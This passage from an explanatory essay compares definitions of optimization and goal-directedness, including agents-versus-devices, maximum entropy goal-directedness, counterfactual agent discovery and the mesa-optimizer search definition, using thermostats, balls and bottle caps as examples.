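Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. A *device* hypothesis describes a system by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. An *agent* hypothesis describes it by a goal and assumes that it usually chooses the best action for that goal. The observer works out how probable the observed behaviour is under each hypothesis, then takes a weighted average for all the devices (M_d) and another for all the agents (M_g). If the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

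P(agent | behaviour) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

In the most general version, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight. Suppose one goal and one rule both predict a system's behaviour perfectly, and no other hypothesis matters. The probability that the system is an agent is then 50% if the two descriptions are equally long, but only one in 1,025 if the rule's description is ten bits shorter.

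Orseau and colleagues treat a falling stone as a device because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. They agree with Dennett that the thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple. They also consider the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while its goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words.

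The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on the triangle's last move and what is in front of it, while an agent heads for a balloon. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 900 to one in favour of an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent. One that followed the walls counted as a device, although an observer might have said it wanted to avoid them.

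The agent descriptions are short partly because they leave out the planning needed to turn a goal into actions. An observer who knows that AlphaGo's goal is to win still needs to be good at Go to predict its next move. In the general version, the devices include a program that combines a planner with a goal, so the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of the planner.

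Orseau and colleagues consider reducing the weight of devices that need a lot of computing time. The planner's computing time would then count against devices but not against agents, and everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest reducing the weight of agents, for example by counting the length of each goal twice. The ban on arbitrary choices is meant to prevent this sort of adjustment. They acknowledge that the answer depends on the observer's knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation.

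### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The measure by MacDermott and colleagues, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, compares a goal with random behaviour rather than with a mechanism. It works as follows:

1. Choose which variable is the system's decision and which variables its goal could concern.
2. Choose a utility function, which says how good each result would be.
3. For every average utility that the system could achieve, find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it pursues it.
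4. Find which of these model behaviours best predicts the actual behaviour, and subtract the score of a random guess.

In symbols,

MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( log₂ q(d | s) − log₂ (1/n) ) ]

Here s is the situation, d is the option the system takes and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the system's decisions, E averages over its actual behaviour, and q ranges over the model behaviours from step 3.

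In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. A random guess predicts each move with a probability of 1/2. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best model predicts its moves with certainty, and the score is 1 bit. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model does the same, and the score is 0.28 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.69 and 0.19.)

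The same calculation applies to a thermostat that switches on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. If it never makes a mistake, it scores 1 bit per decision, the most any system can score with two options. A ball that always rolls towards the centre also scores 1 bit if rolling left or right counts as its decision. A bottle cap with only one option scores 0 bits, because a random guess is always correct.

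| System | What the modeller calls its decision | Goal | Bits per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | On or off | Room near 20 °C | 1 |
| Thermostat that is right 80% of the time | On or off | Room near 20 °C | 0.28 |
| Ball | Roll left or right | Closer to the centre | 1 |
| Ball | Roll in one of 360 directions | Closer to the centre | 8.5 |
| Cap | No options | Water in the bottle | 0 |
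| Cap | Stay on or come off | Water in the bottle | 1 |

The table shows that the result depends on what the modeller counts as a decision. If the cap's two options are staying on and coming off, it always does the right one and scores as well as the thermostat. Describing the ball's movement more finely raises its score far above both. The modeller in effect chooses a baseline in Step 1, because the measure compares the system with something that picks at random from the listed options.

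A sensible rule would count something as an option only if the system sometimes does it without any change to its parts. The thermostat then has two options and the cap has one. But the ball still has all its directions as options, and a loose cap scores higher than a good one. A cap that pops off one time in 100 has two options and scores 0.92 bits, while a cap that never comes off has one option and scores zero.

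A system that always does the wrong thing also gets the maximum score. If someone crosses the thermostat's wires so that it heats a warm room and leaves a cold one unheated, the thermostat scores 1 bit for the goal of keeping the room near 20 °C. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

The score also depends on which goal is tested. Suppose a thermostat's contact sticks and the heater never turns off. If the room is too cold half the time, and heating a warm room is as bad as failing to heat a cold one, the thermostat scores zero for keeping the room near 20 °C. It scores 1 bit for making the room as hot as possible. A researcher who tries every goal and keeps the highest score will therefore rate the broken thermostat as goal-directed as a working one.

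A theorem in the paper formalises the idea that the liver affects income only through health. If a decision affects one thing only through another, its score for the nearer thing is at least as high. The liver would therefore score at least as high for health as for income. But as with the earlier version of this idea, the same reasoning applies to things nearer still, down to the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation scores the maximum for its own actions, if the possible goals are varied enough. For this reason, they advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

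MacDermott and colleagues also tested how the score changes when a goal gets easier. An agent had to cross a small grid to a goal region without falling off a cliff. As the region grew from one square to three, the best strategy's score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four squares. They explain the general fall by saying that success is weaker evidence of a goal when many strategies succeed. When they instead searched for a goal that fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal predicted its route better than the full goal region did.

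### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that a test based only on what a system actually does may give the wrong answer when the system suits an outcome by accident. A rock might happen to be just the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

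A mouse in the middle of three squares in a row illustrates the test. The cheese is in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left gets it 30%, so the mouse should go right. If someone starts usually putting the cheese on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start going left. It should also go left if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

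If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. This test separates goals from side effects better than the removal test, which could not distinguish health from money as the liver's goal.

The cap and the ball both fail the test. The cap does not change if someone cuts a hole in the side of the bottle, even though blocking the neck no longer keeps the water in. The ball still rolls downhill if someone turns the bowl over, even though this takes it away from the centre.

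Kenton and colleagues consider what would happen if a heater started to cool the room instead of warming it. An existing thermostat would keep using it as before, so the thermostat is not an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent. They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting when training ends.

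A definition of optimization runs into trouble whether it leaves out a system's creators or includes them. If it leaves them out, Deep Blue doesn't qualify as an optimizer, because it would keep trying to checkmate its opponent even if checkmate started to count as a loss. If it includes them, Deep Blue and the thermostat qualify, but so does the bottle cap, since its designers would have made it wider if bottles had wider necks. The same problem arose when one commenter tried to trace the cap's effects back to a designer. A ball in a natural hollow doesn't qualify either way.

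The test is outcome-based, because an observer can replace the heater without opening the thermostat. But the system needs a chance to find out about the change, and the observer has to know how to inform it. This is easy with people, who can be told. A language model may also adapt at once if it reads that two of its tools have swapped functions, so it could pass the test without its creators.

The result still depends on how the observer describes the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which other variables the model includes, and that using broader variables may affect whether the method finds an agent. Their method also requires distinguishing ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as the rule it uses to decide. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing determines which variables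 are mechanisms. The method finds an agent when the mouse's variables are labelled this way, but finds none in essentially the same model without the labels.

### When the source code is known

Filan rejected definitions based on prediction for a practical reason. These definitions call something an optimizer if people can predict its behaviour from a goal but can't usefully predict it from its mechanism. Anyone with a program's source code can compute what it will do, so the program would not count as an optimizer for that person. But AI developers have the code and still want to know whether their systems optimize.

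Yudkowsky accepts that his condition depends on what the observer knows. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he says that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. If so, whether humans are optimizers depends on the observer. This is hard to accept in a definition meant to identify dangerous systems, because humans would be just as able to pursue their goals whoever observed them.

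Comparing the lengths of the two descriptions avoids part of the problem. AlphaGo's developers have all of its parameters, but "it wants to win at Go" is still a far shorter description than listing them. The comparison doesn't help with simple programs, such as one that finds a square root. Its code is only a few lines long, so a description of its goal isn't much shorter, but the program is still optimizing.

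Bennett also replies to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought that, under the unity condition, an animal could lose its goals because scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett says the condition depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. Reading a system's source code would then reveal whether it had a goal, but would not change whether it had one. This makes the condition less dependent on the observer but more dependent on the system's structure.

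The commenter who compared boiling-water bubbles to bacteria thought that people see agency only where they don't understand how something works. This resembles Okasha's suggestion that people project goals onto nature. A poked worm seems to suffer, but someone who fully understood its physics might see its wriggling as more like a bubble's movement. Bennett's reply applies here too. Ignorance may explain why people mistake a bubble for an agent, but it doesn't follow that agency is just ignorance.

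Another commenter suggested that an optimizer must sense something, have at least two options, and link what it senses to those options in a way that tends to improve some result. The bottle cap doesn't qualify because it senses nothing and has only one option. Bubbles would qualify only if moving in another direction counted as an "option" for them. The commenter was happy to leave this vague and treat bubbles as optimizers whenever that was useful. Like MEG, the proposal lets the observer decide what counts as an option.

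### A stone, a black hole and the choice of model

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that this dependence is unavoidable. They first change the example of the mouse and the cheese by replacing the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so there is no difference between behaving randomly and doing everything possible to get the cheese. In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random behaviour again looks the same as pursuing a goal.

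Rajcic and Søgaard concede that MEG may already deal with the stone, because MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect. They think the black hole case is less clear. The mouse chooses between routes, but whether its choice affects the result depends on how the modeller describes the result. If the only result is "in the black hole", the score is zero because every route has the same utility, but the score can be positive if the time of arrival also matters.

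The zeros are less damaging than they look if, as MacDermott and colleagues say, MEG measures evidence of a goal rather than the goal itself. A prisoner chained to a wall may desperately want to leave, but staying there provides no evidence of this. Likewise, a zero doesn't prove that the bottle cap is not an optimizer, because Armstrong's superintelligent cap would sit as still as an ordinary one until someone tried to remove it.

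A harder problem for any such measure is how to specify the goal. A tennis player might want to win, to win by a certain margin or to win quickly, and one match may fit all three. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score describes how well a model fits a system. They don't reject such measures, but want researchers to be open about the assumptions behind them.

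Their argument relies partly on Dennett's approach, in which several descriptions can be equally good if each predicts successfully. Dennett himself concluded that belief is objective, even though only a particular strategy reveals it. These positions are close, because observers who agree on a system's decisions, its possible goals and the situations it faces will calculate the same MEG score. Speed also depends on a choice, since a passenger sitting on a train is still relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track. But physicists can convert one speed into the other, and they know that both describe the same motion. Nobody has an equivalent rule for deciding whether a cap that scores 0 bits under one description and 1 bit under another is an optimizer.

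## Looking for search or a represented goal inside

Under the structural definition by Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimizer if the algorithm it physically runs searches for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. This depends on what is inside the system, which is the same however an observer lists the system's options. A bottle cap, for example, consists of a plastic disc, a thread and a liner under any such list.

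The cap fails this test because it runs no algorithm. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the optimizer was the cap's designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle. Likewise, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the finished network generally just classifies images without optimizing anything itself. The removal test needed the cap's history to reach this conclusion, whereas here an inspector can examine the cap and the designer separately.

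The definition is still in use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the term *mesa-optimizer*, Hubinger and colleagues' name for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Such a model might search for a good answer by planning instead of memorizing an output for each situation.

### Why the definition is about internals

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI safety, Hubinger said he and his colleagues wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Filan objected that training mostly selects for behaviour, so it might be easier to predict that a network will behave like an optimizer than what it will be like inside.

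Hubinger agreed about training, but pointed out that many networks can behave identically on the training examples. The network that emerges depends on the training procedure's *inductive biases*, its tendencies to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well. If the procedure favours simple networks, for example, a researcher needs to know how simple an optimizer is internally. Hubinger expects search to do well by this standard, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules and also works well in new situations.

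This is a good reason to study search, and the definition would also satisfy Filan's wish for a criterion that people can apply to code without running it. But a concept can help people predict the results of training without covering everything that optimizes.

### The ball as gradient descent

The ball is a harder case than the cap, because in thick syrup it follows a standard optimization algorithm. Let V(x) be the ball's energy of height, which is proportional to the height of the wall at x. The pull towards the centre is then −V′(x), where V′(x) is the slope of V, and the equation of motion becomes

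m x″ = −V′(x) − c x′

With heavy friction, the ball barely accelerates, so the term on the left is close to zero. What remains is

x′ = −V′(x)/c

The ball moves downhill at a speed proportional to the slope. Over a short time h, its position changes from x to about x − (h/c)V′(x). This is gradient descent, the method Flint's square-root program uses, with step size h/c. *Gradient flows and proximal splitting methods* (2019) also obtains the algorithm by dividing the continuous equation into steps.

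Suppose the syrup raises c to 25 kilograms per second for the 100-gram ball, while k stays at 2.5 newtons per metre. At any moment, the ball's speed is then about a tenth of its remaining distance per second. A program that subtracts a thousandth of x from x every hundredth of a second does nearly the same. If both start at 5 cm, both are at 4.524 cm after one second.

Even a ball that swings back and forth has a counterpart in software, the "heavy-ball" algorithm, in which the estimate keeps some of its momentum from one step to the next. Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2025) study this algorithm in *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems*. The algorithm's continuous version is the equation of motion for a ball with mass and friction.

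The ball in syrup doesn't always end up where plain gradient descent would. *Singular perturbation in heavy ball dynamics* (Josz and Li, 2024) describes a landscape with two curved valleys and a pass between them. A massless ball that starts on a certain line rolls to the top of the pass and stops there. A ball with a small sideways speed and a little mass, however little, drifts off the line and ends up in a valley. In a bowl with one lowest point, both balls would end up there.

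### What a computer has that the ball lacks

Flint's program in *The ground of optimization* barely stores its objective, though storing one is a possible difference between a computer and a bottle cap or a bowl. One line computes (x² − 2)², but nothing else in the program uses the result. The updates depend only on the slope, so the program would take the same steps to the same answer if that line were deleted.

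A commenter on *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, an essay that asks whether evolution fits the search definition, gives an even clearer example. A single instruction multiplies y by 1.5 − xy²/2. Repeating it brings y closer to 1/√x. With x = 4 and a first guess of 0.3, successive results are 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and 0.500. The program is minimizing the gap between x and 1/y², but this gap appears nowhere in the instruction. The commenter asks why it should matter whether a program's objective is written down if the process is the same either way.

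The commenter suspects that Hubinger and colleagues wanted to rule out contrived objectives, such as the cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A looser requirement could do this, namely that someone can work out the objective fairly directly from the mechanism, without simulating the whole process. The single instruction meets this requirement, but so does the ball, since anyone can measure the height of the bowl with a ruler before putting a ball in it.

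Another possible requirement, that an optimizer evaluate alternatives, would exclude both the ball and ordinary gradient descent. A program that tests the points just to the left and right of its estimate and keeps the better one would qualify. But the ball never tests a point without going there, and gradient descent only calculates the slope at its current estimate and moves. Gradient descent is the usual method of training neural networks, and Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a standard optimizer.

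A more promising difference is that a computer can evaluate options without carrying them out. In *search in territory vs search in map*, Wentworth imagines someone looking through a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They could compare the actual rocks on a balance, always keeping the best so far. Or they could weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same algorithm there. The spreadsheet is a "map" of the rocks, and the searcher still has to go back to the pile to get the chosen rock. Wentworth says that route planners also search a map, while thermostats and water flowing downhill search the world itself.

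By this standard, the ball differs from a program that trains a neural network. The program can pass through thousands of bad settings harmlessly because only the final network matters, whereas the ball actually occupies every position it passes through. But suppose someone builds a bowl in the shape of a function's graph, drops in a ball and uses its resting place to find where the function is lowest. The ball's positions now represent numbers, although it rolls exactly as before. If this use makes the ball an optimizer, the definition no longer depends only on internal structure.

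The definition could instead require the system itself to use the result. A chess program scores possible moves and then plays one of them, but the ball does nothing with its resting place. This requirement excludes the ball for a good reason, and it fits the trained networks that worry Hubinger and colleagues. It also excludes Flint's program, which only prints a number. The program would qualify if the system included the person who reads the number, but then the ball would also qualify together with the person who reads the ruler.

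### A target without a search

The thermostat represents its target in its dial setting, more plainly than Flint's program does, and compares the temperature with that setting. But it follows its rule without comparing what would happen with the heater on to what would happen with it off, so it doesn't meet the search definition. Filan suggested it to Hubinger as a system that has an objective only in its behaviour. Hubinger called it "a little bit of an edge case" because it is so simple, but agreed that it was probably a good example.

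Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that the search definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. In *selection*, a process can try any option, evaluate it and discard it, so only the final choice matters. In *control*, a process gets a single path through the world, and each action affects what it can do next. *Control vs Selection* illustrates the difference with a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer towards its target. Someone who could teleport anywhere and back could instead find the target by visiting different places.

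The thermostat is a controller. A chess program is also a controller, because it can't take back a move in a real game, but it uses selection when it considers many moves before playing one.

| System | Represents an objective or target | Compares options | Can discard a trial without consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Ball in syrup | Only in the shape of the bowl | No | No |
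| Flint's program | Only through the slope | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes, on the dial | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Demski points out that selection depends largely on what happens inside a process, whereas control depends on how effective the process is. He suggests that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a high one, but does not provide one. A measure based only on outcomes would also have to deal with the ball in the bowl. He also considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

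Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, sets a weaker requirement than search. In *Intentions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he says that having a goal requires persistence and some image or description of the desired state. His example is Builder, a program that stacks blocks into a tower and rebuilds it if someone knocks it down. Builder overcomes harder obstacles than a rolling ball does, but it might only be finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks. Minsky would agree that it wants a tower only if it contained something like a description of one.

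Minsky says the thermostat seems to have a goal because its dial describes the desired temperature and it keeps adjusting the room to match. The cap and the ball contain no such description. Minsky's account is close to Okasha's view that goal-directedness needs an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. But Minsky doesn't think the distinction is deep. He notes that the physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert showed how to predict a ball's motion perfectly by assuming that its goal is to reduce its own energy. Minsky considers it futile to ask whether such systems "really" want anything.

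In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) requires more than a stored target for agency. He scores systems on nine elements, giving one point for each that is fully present and half a point for each that is partly present. The thermostat scores two out of nine (22%). It gets half a point for feedback, because it senses the effects of its switching but never changes its rule in response. It gets nothing for judging how much a situation matters, because it only checks whether the temperature has crossed a threshold. Ferreira requires at least some of this judgement, so he doesn't count the thermostat as an agent.

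An automation rule that runs on a schedule also scores 22%, although it doesn't sense the effects of its actions. The total therefore doesn't reflect the feedback loop that distinguishes a thermostat from a timer. In addition, Ferreira's criteria concern agency, and a system could optimize without meeting them.

### What counts as search and as representation

Structural definitions use terms that themselves need defining. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

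*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) makes "search" more precise with a checklist for planning inside trained agents that move boxes to targets. Researchers should be able to predict an agent's movements several steps ahead from its internal state. The agent should also refine its plan over successive internal steps, revise a route that turns out to be blocked or inferior, and extend several partial plans at once. Meeting these criteria is much better evidence of search than winning is. But the checklist also requires the information to appear in a particular type of network layer, so it would need changes for a network with a different design.

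*Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) recommends looking for the substeps of search instead of the whole process. This could reveal how search develops during training. But a network might have only some of the substeps, so a definition would have to specify how many are enough.

Filan tested the phrase "explicitly represented" with an imaginary program that finds a path through a maze. A careless programmer named one of its functions "my_utility", which measures the length of a path, and another "my_maximizer", which minimizes whatever it receives. The names suggest that the program looks for the longest path, but it finds the shortest. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is a short path, and that researchers need tools that show what a program's parts do, not just what they seem to be for.

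Filan then pointed out that real optimizers don't fully maximize anything. If a program's objective is whatever it achieves, its internal objective is the same as the one in its behaviour. If its objective is what some part of it represents, someone has to say which part, and the labels can mislead. Hubinger replied that the definition is meant only for systems with a fairly coherent objective and search process, and that many systems have neither. The definition can still cover the clear cases, but it doesn't settle the unclear ones.

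The same physical process can also fit several descriptions of what it computes. If someone writes numbers along the wall of the bowl, with 1.414 at the centre, the ball in syrup computes the square root of two by settling there. An observer who could choose the labels after watching could describe almost anything that changes as a search. It helps to require that the observer fix the labels beforehand and that they still work after a disturbance. But the ball also passes this test, because the equation for gradient descent correctly predicts its motion after any push.

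A commenter on Wentworth's essay similarly objects that a map is itself physical, so the two kinds of search differ only in where they store information. Wentworth leaves open how to recognize a map, or a search that uses one, inside a physical system.

A system that clearly performs search may still achieve very little. Suppose a delivery robot has an old street map and plans every trip over a bridge that no longer exists. It compares thousands of routes by length, so it is an optimizer under the search definition, but it never arrives. Under Demski's distinction between selection and control, the robot does well as a selector if it picks a good route on its map, but does well as a controller only if it delivers the parcel.

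A system can also achieve a great deal without much search. OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. Hubinger guessed that it relied mostly on rules of thumb and had no very coherent internal objective, although it behaved as if it were trying to win. If he was right, the search definition might exclude OpenAI Five and include the robot that never arrives.

### Two mechanisms with the same outcomes

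Supporters of a structural definition can still argue that outcomes alone could never show whether a system is an optimizer. Suppose one program plays noughts and crosses by searching ahead, and another looks up each position in a table that the first program filled in. Both make the same move in every position. The searching program might take slightly longer, but someone could slow the other down to match. An outcome-based definition has to treat the two programs alike, whereas the search definition counts only the first as an optimizer.

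This proves that no outcome-based definition can agree with the search definition in every case, but not that the search definition is right. Someone who thinks that both programs optimize, or that neither does, can accept that they work differently and deny that the difference matters, so the argument persuades only people who already think it matters.

In practice, observers know only that two systems produced the same outcomes under every disturbance tested. Hubinger calls this problem *unidentifiability*. The agent trained only with red doors is an example, because observers couldn't tell what it was heading for until it was put in a maze with blue doors. But an outcome-based definition can cover untested conditions, so the problem lies in the testing rather than the definition.

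People who care only about effects have a strong reply in noughts and crosses, because anyone who plays against the two programs will get the same results and so has no practical reason to classify them differently. A table that steered a power grid into a blackout would do as much damage as a program that searched for a way to cause one. Flint goes further. He drops the word "optimizer" and asks only whether a whole system tends towards its target.

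The reply is weaker when nobody can check every situation. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, too many to test or store in a table. Two chess programs might agree in a million positions and differ in the next, perhaps because one searches and the other relies on rules that don't fit that position. So even someone who cares only about effects has a reason to look inside the programs, to predict what each will do in new positions. But they would be using the internals as evidence, and could keep a definition that refers only to outcomes.

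Hubinger's own position leaves room for this, since he said in the interview that there wasn't necessarily anything wrong with defining optimization by behaviour.
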